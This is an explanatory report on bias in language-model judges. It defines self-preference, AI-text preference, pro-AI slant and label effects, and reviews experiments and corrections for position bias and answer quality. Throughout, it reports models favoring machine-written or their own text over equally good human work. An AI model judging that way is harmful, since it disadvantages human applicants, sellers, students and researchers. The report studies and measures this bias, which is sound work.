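# Self-preference and pro-AI bias when language models judge applicants, students and research

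## How language models judge work, and four biases to keep apart

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) asked to choose between, score or rank pieces of work, such as résumés, student essays, research papers or product advertisements. Its judgments may depend on things other than merit, including who or what wrote the text. Press coverage tends to group at least four different tendencies under the headline "AI prefers AI". Experimenters detect each of them in a different way, and two of them can push the same model's judgments in opposite directions.

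### What the judge is and how it reaches a verdict

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model text and it learns to predict how a passage continues. Each mistake leads to small changes in the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside its network. Post-training then refines this base model for use, for instance by rewarding outputs that people liked and penalising those they did not. No one needs to write down what makes an essay good at either stage. The finished model's standard for judging an essay comes from its training, and an applicant or a student cannot read that standard the way they could read a marking scheme.

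Turning the model into a judge takes only a prompt, the text a user gives it to respond to. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) printed the prompts they used in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In one, the model is told to act as an impartial judge and to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It is given a question and two answers, marked A and B, and must write a short explanation followed by a code for A, B or a tie. With another prompt, the model rates a single answer from 1 to 10. In both cases the verdict is generated text, which ordinary software then picks out and counts. In this report, words like "prefer" and "favor" describe a regularity in those verdicts, not what the model feels.

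Zheng and colleagues wanted a faster and cheaper way to compare chatbots than using human raters. Language models have since been used to judge work by people too. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, list grading student essays and screening job applications among the uses of model judges. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes their use in research, where AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave every paper in full review a labeled AI review as additional input.

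The judge can look at one text, two texts or many. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates and R is the result, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. With n = 1 the method is pointwise, as when the judge gives a single essay a 7. With n = 2 it is pairwise, and with more than two it is listwise, as when an employer pastes in ten résumés and asks for the best four.

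These formats can give conflicting results. A judge may score one text 5 and another 4, then fail to pick the first when comparing them side by side. It may also choose X over Y and Y over Z without choosing X over Z. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the methods, describes both inconsistencies. A bias measured on pairs therefore may not appear in a tool that assigns scores.

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. Two hundred applications make 19,900 pairs, or 39,800 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. An institution with a large pool therefore has good reason to use scores or lists instead, although scores are likely to drift more than pairwise results when the institution changes its judge model. Experimenters still often use pairs because the two texts can describe the same candidate or product and differ only in who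 wrote the description.

### Four tendencies

- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text written by the same model over equally good text from anyone else. Example: a hiring tool built on GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, picks the résumé summary that GPT-4o wrote over an equally good one from a rival model.
- AI-text preference is a judge's tendency to favor machine-written text in general over human text, whichever model wrote it. Example: a shopping assistant recommends the kettle whose description came from a chatbot, although shoppers like the seller's own description as well or better.
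- Pro-AI slant is a model's tendency, when it advises or estimates, to rate AI careers, products, investments or automation above what the evidence supports. Example: a model overestimates the salary of a machine-learning job by more than it overestimates the salary of a comparable job outside AI.
- A label effect is a change in the verdict that comes only from telling the judge who wrote the work. Example: a story loses to its rival under the heading "AI-generated" and beats the same rival under the heading "human-written".

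Self-preference and AI-text preference are the hardest to tell apart, because one very common experiment, in which a model chooses between its own text and a person's, cannot distinguish them. A model that chooses its own text may be favoring its own output or any text that reads as machine-written. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) uses "self-preference" both for a model choosing its own text over human text and for a model choosing its own text over another model's, though it reports the two comparisons separately. Under the stricter definition above, only the comparison with another model's text tests for self-preference itself, and a result against human text may reflect both biases.

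Differences in quality also complicate the measurement, because a model that writes well and judges fairly will often choose its own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to raw self-win rates and compare only answers of nearly equal quality. They also allow for the opposite bias, in which a model marks down its own output. To measure AI-text preference, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, have people choose between the same texts as the models without knowing who wrote them. In these experiments, on products, paper abstracts and films, a model counts as biased only if it picks the machine-written text more often than people do.

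Pro-AI slant concerns a text's subject matter, not who wrote it, so a careers guide written by a person can still be full of advice to study machine learning. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) also distinguishes prominence from bias. A model that puts AI at the top of a list of promising careers gives it prominence, but that ranking alone can't be called wrong, because there is no authoritative list of how often AI belongs there. Salary estimates can be checked against wage records, so an experimenter can compare the errors for AI jobs with the errors for similar jobs outside AI.

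To measure label effects, experimenters keep the texts fixed and change what the judge is told about who or what wrote them. Haverals and Martin used three conditions: no labels, correct labels, and labels swapped between the texts. The condition without labels is a blind evaluation, meaning that the judge isn't told who or what wrote the work. The judge may still pick up clues from the style, so AI-text preference can still affect its choice. The same judge can choose machine prose when blind and reject it once a label identifies it. When studies differ on whether AI judges "favor AI" or "penalize AI", the first thing to check is whether the judge saw a label.

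One case can involve all four biases. For example, a funder might screen a grant proposal on automating hospital records with the same model the applicant used to draft it, and the proposal might include a note disclosing that use. If the proposal scores well, the funder cannot tell from the score alone whether the reason was the model's own phrasing, machine-like prose in general, the topic or merit, or whether the note raised or lowered the score.

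### Choice share and selection gap

Most of the figures in this field are based on choice share, written p, which is the fraction of paired comparisons in which the judge chooses one kind of text. A judge that picks the machine-written version in 70 of 100 pairs has p = 0.70 for machine-written text. A judge with no preference has p = 0.50.

Some papers report the selection gap instead, which is the choice share of one text minus that of its rival. In a two-way choice the rival gets whatever is left, 1 − p, so

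selection gap = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The gap ranges from −1 (the judge never picks the text) through 0 (no preference) to +1 (the judge always picks it). The choice share is the gap plus 1, divided by 2.

In one of the best-known results on the subject, Xu and colleagues report a self-preference bias of 82% for GPT-4o against human-written résumé summaries, after adjusting for measurable features of the writing. This figure is a selection gap, which is how often the model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human one. At equal measured quality, GPT-4o therefore chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time, not 82% and 18% as most people would read an "82% bias".

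The paper also describes such gaps misleadingly, as when it says a model is 82% "more likely" to select its own résumé. Taken literally, this would mean that the model chose its own text 1.82 times for each time it chose the human text, or about 65% of the time. The actual ratio is 91 to 9, roughly ten to one, so the paper should say "82 percentage points" instead.

| Choice share | Selection gap | Times chosen for each time the rival is chosen |
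|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 1 |
| 58% | 16 points | 1.4 |
| 75% | 50 points | 3 |
| 91% | 82 points | 10.1 |

The experimenter needs a rule for ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the formula still holds, and the gap equals the share of wins minus the share of losses. If the experimenter drops ties, p describes only the pairs the judge decided, which may be a small and unusual share of all pairs.

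A label effect is also measured in percentage points, but it is the difference between how often the same text is chosen under two sets of labels. If a machine-written passage wins 45% of the time with correct labels and 60% with the labels switched, the effect is 15 points. Pro-AI slant is usually measured by how far an estimate differs from the recorded value, so a "10%" from one kind of study may not be comparable to a "10%" from another.

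### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's habit of choosing the first or second item regardless of its content. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, compared two chatbots' answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. It chose the first answer because it found it more detailed. When the researchers swapped the answers, it chose the other one, now in first place, for the same reason. Their standard prompt told the judge to avoid position biases, but the three models they tested with it still showed a strong bias.

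A study that always put the machine-written text first could not separate a preference for machine text from a preference for whichever text comes first. The usual remedy is to show the model every pair in both orders, so that each text benefits equally from its position. With many pairs, randomizing the order achieves the same balance on average.

Showing both orders stops the position habit from favoring either text. It does not stop the habit from hiding a preference, and Laurito and colleagues give an example with figures. Imagine a judge that takes the first item in 80% of comparisons, whatever it contains. In the other 20% it responds to the texts, and there it picks the AI text 90% of the time. Across both orders the AI text stands first in half of the comparisons, so it wins half of those that position settles:

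p = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58.

The judge picks the AI text nine times in ten when the content decides, but the overall choice share of 58% makes this preference look mild. The 58% is an average across the two orders. The AI text would win 98% of the time in first place (0.80 + 0.18) and 18% of the time in second place, so testing only one order would have given a useless result.

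The same sum works for any judge of this kind. Let f be the fraction of comparisons that position settles and q the choice share in the rest. Then p = f/2 + (1 − f)q, and a little algebra gives

2p − 1 = (1 − f)(2q − 1).

Position bias shrinks the selection gap by the factor 1 − f. In the example the gap falls from 80 points to 16.

The 58% applies to an applicant whose résumé goes through this judge in random order. The 90% is more relevant to how the judge responds to machine prose, but it calls for some caution because it covers only the comparisons decided by content. Position probably decides more often when the texts are closely matched, and the judge may have little preference in those pairs. Laurito and colleagues therefore say that the true bias "could be as high as 90%".

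The counting rule can also change the result a lot. Zheng and colleagues used a cautious rule in which a text wins only if the judge chooses it in both orders, and a verdict that flips counts as a tie. Suppose position decides the same 80% of pairs each time, so that those pairs become ties, and the AI text wins 90% of the rest. For the same judge, one study could correctly report a 58% win rate for the AI text by averaging over both orders, and another could correctly report 90% by leaving out ties.

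The direction of the bias varies by model. Most of the judges in the 2023 tests favored the first item, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that some models favor the first position, some the last, and some neither. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which swapped the order of paired summaries, three newer models favored the second item, Claude-Haiku-4.5 strongly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash slightly. The arithmetic above is the same in either direction.

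*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as the distance between the first item's win rate and one half, with every pair shown in both orders. The imaginary judge above would score 0.40, since its first item wins 90% of the time. The real judges scored from 0.002 to 0.192, and the reasoning and frontier models generally did better than the small, cheap ones but still showed some bias. By the formula above, a judge that scores 0.192 and picks AI text 90% of the time on content would show a choice share of about 75%. At 0.002 the loss is negligible. The 58% example therefore illustrates the mechanism with an extreme case, and with a good current judge the correction may be too small to bother with.

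Order is harder to balance in lists than in pairs, because ten résumés can be arranged in more than three million orders, too many for an employer to try. The practical substitute is to shuffle the list several times and average the results. Order can still matter when a model scores texts one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* also reports that reordering the criteria in a scoring rubric can shift the scores enough to change which candidate ranks first.

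## Experiments that set AI text against human text

Economists often test for discrimination in hiring by sending out job applications that differ in a single detail. In a study published in 2007, Carlsson and Rooth sent employers in Sweden identical letters, some under a Swedish-sounding name and others under an Arab-sounding one, so a difference in the replies suggested that the name had an effect. Laurito and colleagues modeled their test of AI-text preference on this design, varying the prose style instead of the name.

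Laurito and colleagues kept the item on offer the same and changed only its description. A person wrote one description and a language model wrote the other, and the prompt did not identify which was which. The judge had to choose the product, paper or film rather than the better piece of writing. If it consistently chose items with machine-written descriptions, it was either treating the prose as evidence about the item or favoring that prose for reasons unrelated to the task, and Laurito and colleagues count both as faults.

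### How the experiments worked

The human texts were descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and Wikipedia's plot summaries of 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote competing texts for these items. The same five then acted as judges, which gives 25 pairings of writer and judge for each kind of item. The judges saw each pair of texts in both orders.

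The models wrote from different material in each of the three experiments, which affects how closely the two texts in a pair match. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the model read everything except the abstract. The researchers also had to specify a length, because the models' abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, the model got only the title and year and had to supply the plot from its training, so two summaries of the same film could differ in content as well as style.

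The judging prompts imitated questions people might ask an assistant, such as which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review. The judge answered in its own words, and a second query extracted its choice. The researchers dropped answers that contained no clear choice.

For the human baseline, Laurito and colleagues recruited 13 research assistants. Six worked on each dataset, and they could say they had no preference. The AI texts they saw were all by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the share of choices in which people picked the AI text from the share in which the models did.

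### How large the effect was

| Items | Writer of the AI text | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

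The models' figures are averages across the judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) later recalculated the results for each judge from the experiment's public data. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The average selection gap was +78 points for the models and −28 for people, so the two groups had opposite preferences.

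The effect is much smaller in the other rows. It disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries and falls in between for the abstracts. On average, language models prefer AI text, but the size of the preference depends heavily on which model wrote the text and what the text describes.

### Why products make a stronger case than abstracts

Laurito and colleagues use the human assistants' choices as a rough upper limit on real signs of quality. If a machine-written description gave a good reason to buy the product, people should respond to it too. For products, however, the assistants preferred the sellers' own descriptions, so better writing does not easily explain the models' choices.

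The feature list came from the seller's text, so the machine-written product description could rearrange or embellish the facts but had no new ones. That left little for models to notice that people would miss.

Exaggeration might still matter if models believe sales claims that people discount. In the 2024 preprint of the study, which used partly different models and had no film experiment, Laurito and colleagues noticed that the machine descriptions tended to overstate, so they tried a second prompt that no longer asked for an attractive description. GPT-4 as judge chose GPT-4's descriptions 88% of the time with the original prompt and 87% with the plainer one. The largest drop among the preprint's eight judges was ten percentage points. Exaggeration may explain a little of the preference, but probably not most of it.

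People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 61% of the time, so some of the models' 78% preference may reflect good judgment. An abstract is a sample of the paper's writing, and a clear abstract is some evidence of a clear paper, whereas a well-written product description doesn't make the product better. The preprint therefore calls the diagnosis of discrimination clear for products but inconclusive for papers. The published article treats the remaining gap between models and people as evidence of bias with papers too, though it describes the human test as small and preliminary.

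That caution is justified because, with six assistants per dataset, one person with unusual taste can shift the result. If the assistants shared the work equally, one who chose the AI text 60 percentage points more or less often than the others would move the average by 10 points. This is most of the gap for GPT-4's film summaries but far less than the 53-point gap for products. The assistants were also not shoppers spending their own money or researchers choosing papers in their own field.

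A smaller problem is that the researchers counted ties differently for people and models. In the preprint, people judged GPT-4's abstracts 279 times. They chose the AI text 167 times and the human text 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The reported 60% is 167 out of 279, so every "no preference" counts against the AI text. For the models, the researchers dropped undecided answers. Doing the same for people would raise the share who chose the AI text to 65%. If the published figures follow the same rule, the gap between models and people for GPT-4's abstracts is closer to 12 points than 17. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the same correction raises the preprint's human figure only from 28% to 30%.

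The models may also have been reacting to traces of the human writers' class, race or nationality, which sometimes appear in human prose but are mostly absent from machine prose. Laurito and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their data whether the models penalized these traces or favored machine prose itself. They suspect the models did both.

### Yu's letter and the reply

The journal later printed a letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), about the study. Yu agreed that the finding was important but questioned whether the human texts were a fair match. Amateur writing may seem less polished even when it contains the same information, so part of the "bias" could be a response to quality. Yu suggested adding human texts written by experts.

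*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) argues that the product descriptions and abstracts were typically expert work already, because online sellers often hire professionals and researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. This doesn't quite fit the original article, which describes the product texts as classified ads by users of an e-commerce site. The discrepancy matters less for products, because the human research assistants preferred the sellers' texts anyway. Yu's objection still has some force for abstracts, and it would be worth testing better human texts.

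Yu also doubted the comparison with discrimination by identity. No one told the judges who wrote each text, so they may have responded to surface patterns in style rather than to AI authorship. Kulveit and colleagues largely agree. They consider identity a helpful way to understand the design, and are content to describe the effect as a halo around a characteristic "AI style". They still think it is a mistake to treat that style as evidence about the goods, and that the harm to human sellers is the same. This seems right about lost sales, but the distinction matters more for remedies, since a person can imitate a style and an institution can try to edit it out before judging.

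Yu's last objection is that models learn from examples of effective communication, so their preferences might reflect efficiency instead of prejudice. The reply is that whether writing is effective depends on its audience. If the audience is people, the product results are evidence against Yu's explanation. If the audience is other AI systems, calling machine prose more effective just restates the concern that AI systems favor it. Yu also asked whether society should correct the bias or give more people access to AI writing tools, which the reply does not address.

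### Do models favor their own text in particular?

GPT-4 often chose product descriptions written by GPT-4, but so did every other judge, so this alone is not evidence of self-preference. Evidence of self-preference would be GPT-4 choosing them more often than expected, given their overall popularity and GPT-4's general preference for machine text.

The design allows this comparison because the same five models wrote and judged. Żatuchin arranged the choice shares in a grid for each dataset, with a row for each writer and a column for each judge, and fitted the model

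share = average + generator effect + selector effect + own-model term + noise.

The generator effect is how much more or less often judges in general choose a given model's text. The selector effect is how much a given judge favors machine text, whichever model wrote it. The own-model term applies only to the five cells where a model judges its own text. In a complete grid like this one, it equals the average of those five cells minus the average of the other twenty.

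| Dataset | Judge and writer are the same model | Judge and writer differ | Own-model term | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three combined | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

To test whether chance could produce such numbers, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the term each time. On products, 29 of the 120 arrangements gave a result at least as large as the real one. For the three datasets together, 17 of the 120 did, a p-value of 0.14. The judge most favorable to a writer was the writer's own model in only four of the 15 rows, compared with the three expected by chance.

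This null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an own-model advantage. In Żatuchin's simulations, the combined data were enough to detect an advantage of 5 percentage points 97% of the time and one of 3.4 points 80% of the time. The experiment could easily have missed much smaller advantages. The null result is weakest for films, which have the largest own-model term and the noisiest data. The chance of detecting a 5-point advantage in the film data was only 42%.

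A more conventional analysis, which treats the 21,828 valid choices as separate pieces of evidence, would have given the opposite answer. It puts the combined own-model effect almost four standard errors above zero, mostly because of the films. But the cells of the grid vary about four times as much as random variation in single choices would predict. For instance, when the researchers ran the same test of GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's film summaries three times, the AI text won 54%, 66% and 70% of the valid choices. Collecting more choices from the same cell does not average out this variation. Żatuchin therefore treats the cell as the unit of evidence, which seems better, and recommends that future studies add models before they add trials.

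Position bias could also have hidden self-preference, and it made Llama 3.1 appear biased against its own text. Llama chose its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than the other judges chose them. Its choice depended on the order of the options for 72% of these items, compared with an average of 26% for the other models, and this pulled its share toward one half. Among the items that a judge decided the same way in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 2 points more often than the others did. The data allow this correction for only four rows of the grid, and it made almost no difference on average across those four.

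The models therefore share a preference for machine-written text. The data show no detectable self-preference, and any that exists is probably below about 4 points, while the gap between the models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions is 41 to 59 points, depending on the judge. For a seller, whether the writing tool and the shopping assistant came from the same company would matter little compared with the quality of the tool, because even the judge least drawn to GPT-4's product descriptions chose them more often than any judge chose GPT-3.5's.

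Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and its business depends partly on whether different systems favor the same text. He discloses this interest, and anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

The result also does not carry over to every task. Żatuchin ran the same test on a grid of four models from a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues and found an own-model term of +0.148, almost eight times as large. In that study, a model answered a question after seeing one passage from a search and one written by a model. A model's own passage repeats the answer it would give anyway, so the model may have favored the passage because it matched that answer. This explanation does not apply in the same way to a choice between two descriptions of the same kettle.

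### Stories, and tests of newer models

All the models in the original experiments came out before 2025. A more recent study, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), extends the comparison to fiction and uses scores instead of choices. It included 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and an LLM judge rated the stories on creativity and ten related qualities without being told who or what wrote them.

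The readers found little difference between the human and AI stories. They rated the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that chance could easily explain. They rated the AI stories clearly higher only for authenticity and elaboration. The LLM judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities, and each difference was statistically significant. For novelty, the readers' averages were 3.03 for human stories and 3.18 for AI stories, while the judge's were 4.20 and 4.90.

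The judge's scores need careful interpretation because it used so little of the scale. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity and five other qualities. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, a gap of 0.10, which is about the same as the readers' gap of 0.11. The judge's gap is significant because its scores hardly vary. Its gap was smaller than the readers' on elaboration but larger on the other nine qualities, which are better evidence that the judge favored AI stories more than people did.

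Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference. In this report's terms it is AI-text preference, because stories by several different models received full marks. The study also shows that the preference can appear when a judge scores texts one at a time, as a grading tool might. A teacher could not use this judge to rank the AI stories by creativity, because they all received the same score.

The evidence for self-preference in newer models is mixed. The clearest null result in Żatuchin's literature survey comes from Guey and Bougault (2026). They used an automatic checker to decide which answers were valid and found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families, though they could not rule out effects below 13 points. Yang and colleagues compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 judges favored their own answers and nine marked them down.

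Favoritism toward related models may be more common. Awuni and colleagues (2026) measured an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for text by other models in the judge's family, and Philipp and colleagues (2026) found advantages of 6.6 and 11.5 points in two families on medical questions. Laurito's data include only one such pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for which the estimate was slightly negative. One pair is too few to rule out effects as large as those in the later studies.

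Newer evidence also suggests that models share a taste. Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out rules for which web content AI search engines favor, and Żatuchin reports that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of those rules. But most of the 2026 tests compare one model's text with another's, so they provide little evidence on whether newer models still prefer machine prose to human prose.

To find out, researchers could have newer models choose between their own work and human work of known quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on tasks from its own work, has a standard that could be used for this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the group grades a model's output against the standards it applies to human employees, and that full marks would mean it could hand the task over to the model. In October the best models averaged 65%. In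 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

If a model chose its own substandard output over human work that met the standard, better quality could not explain the choice. That would not prove a bias toward machine work, because the model might have failed to detect the flaws in its own output. In the October tests, Claude Fable 5.1 drew a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean one. A model that does not detect clutter when drawing a chart may not detect it when judging one either, and it would then prefer its own chart without any bias toward machine work.

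## Telling better work from favored authorship

How often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure bias alone, because that answer may be better. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the judges seemed to favor their own makers' models by large margins, mostly because those models translate well. When the researchers compared each score with the other two judges' scores for the same translation, only the Google judge still showed a clear preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent self-preference also came from better work and two lenient judges.

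To separate quality from bias, an experimenter needs a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. An answer key is the most reliable one. Without a key, researchers compare the judge with other judges, or give it pairs of texts that outside scorers rated about equal.

### Tasks with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 math problems, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and programming tasks that a computer could check. Eleven models each judged their own answers against those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

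Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately and chose their own answers more often. When the two large judges, Qwen2.5-72B and a Llama 3 model of similar size, chose their own answers, they were right 95% to 97% of the time on these math problems and 81% to 89% of the time on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own work mostly for good reason.

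These percentages reflect the models' ability more than their fairness. Suppose a model has the correct answer in 96 of 100 such pairs. If it always chose its own answer without reading either one, 96% of its choices would still be right. A better test is how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of these math pairs and 73% of these general-knowledge pairs. Both results can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 pairs it got right and in 86% of the other four, about 97% of its choices of its own work are still correct.

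### Wrong answers to hard questions

When a model backs its own wrong answer, it may be favoring its own work. A simpler explanation is that it doesn't know how to solve the problem and is therefore a poor judge of anyone's solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control to separate the two explanations.

They define bias as how often the judge picks its own answer minus how often that answer really is the better one. Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is how often it does so when its answer is worse. Then

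bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own worse answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects its own better one. If Acc = 0.7, LSP = 0.9 and ILSP = 0.4, then in 100 comparisons the judge's answer is worse in 30 and better in 70. The judge wrongly picks 12 of the 30 worse answers and wrongly rejects 7 of the 70 better ones. It therefore chooses its own answer 75 times when that answer was better only 70 times, so the bias is 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05.

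This net figure can mislead. A judge that flipped a coin would show no favoritism and would choose its own answer half the time, but its bias would be +0.20 if its answers were better in 30% of comparisons and −0.20 if they were better in 70%. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP, the 40% in the example, and ask how much of it depends on who wrote the answer.

For each question where the judge's answer lost to a rival's, they looked for another model whose answer also lost to that rival. They replaced the judge's answer with this one and asked the judge again. The question is still just as hard, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favor. If it backs the substitute 37% of the time, only 3 of the 40 percentage points are self-preference, and authorship would explain about one of the 12 undeserved wins in the example.

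Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and applied this control to 37,448 comparisons. On average, uncertainty about hard questions explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and 10.4% remained after the control. (The paper's abstract can be misread to mean that 89.6% remained.) Self-preference was still statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task. In 21 of the 54, the judge chose its own worse answers no more often than it chose the substitutes.

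| Judge | Task | Backed its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Programming | 37.8% | +6.5 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Math | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

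Some models have a substantial excess that doesn't show in the average. In the Qwen2.5 family, the excess on general knowledge grew with model size, from 2.8 points in the smallest judge to 19.3 in the largest. Some estimates are uncertain, though, because strong models make few mistakes to study. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess in math comes from only 20 wrong answers.

The control works only if the substitute is about as bad as the answer it replaces, and losing to the same rival doesn't guarantee that. A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake, not because it favors its own work. If it once calculated 42, it may calculate 42 again and prefer that to another model's wrong answer of 35. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Separately, they used only models of similar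 accuracy. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones. For tasks without an answer key, such as translation, they relied on other models to decide which answer was worse, so the evidence there is weaker.

One proposed remedy is to have judges write out their reasoning before deciding. Chen and colleagues had found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but with the control applied, the benefit was inconsistent. With written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's excess rose from 9 to 19 points in math and fell from 10 to −5 points on general knowledge.

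In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) also used checkable answers, but to test whether models resist corrections to their own writing. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write in capital letters. A program confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, so it was judging a change to text it had actually written, not text merely labeled as its own. A model from another family considered the same edit without that conversation history.

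Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes to their own work, while other models rejected 20.4%. This gap of −5.1 points is the opposite of what self-preference would produce, and its 95% interval, from −12.9 to +2.7, seems to leave little room for self-preference. But the gap depends on how strict the other models were. Their rejection rate ranged from 9% to 44% depending on which model wrote the drafts, while the writers' own rate stayed near 15%. More lenient comparison models could have reversed the sign. Guey and Bougault's conclusion that effects smaller than about 13 points remain possible is therefore safer than one based on the interval alone.

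### Other judges as a reference

Most essays and proposals have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead uses "gold" judges, outside models that vote on which answer is better. If a judge chooses its own answers 70% of the time and the gold judges choose them 60% of the time, its self-preference is 10 percentage points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies the same idea to medical answers, comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give it. Writing good answers doesn't in itself raise a model's self-preference score, because the outside judges rank those answers highly too.

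Judges also differ in how generous they are and how much of the scale they use. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as a reference to account for this. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness. The same nine models then scored all the answers. A regression predicted each model's scores from the human scores and the model's general leniency. Any extra points a model gave its own answers, beyond what those two factors explained, counted as self-preference.

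The paper illustrates this with an imaginary judge that gives 0.8 times the human score, plus 0.25 if it wrote the answer. An answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from this judge if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did. The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. The favoritism added roughly 0.02 to a score, but most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so even that could change which of two strong models ranked first.

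Human scores are an imperfect reference. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement averaged 0.28 on a measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If a model gives its own answers credit for a real strength that people overlook, the regression counts the difference as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this by replacing the human scores with those of models outside the judge's family. The same models still favored their own answers, so quality that people miss probably does not explain the result.

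Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score both their own and one another's captions. After adjustment for each judge's leniency and the other judges' scores, all 12 favored their own captions. The measure is in standardized units, so it doesn't show how many points this preference added to a score.

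Both kinds of reference become less reliable when models share a taste. If all models like an answer more than people do, the model that wrote it will seem to favor itself when its verdict is compared with people's. To correct for this, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more often a judge favors its own or a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same excess in six unrelated judges. This leaves only the preference peculiar to the first judge. Most judge-generator pairs still showed a preference, and for one Llama generator it was 5.2 points.

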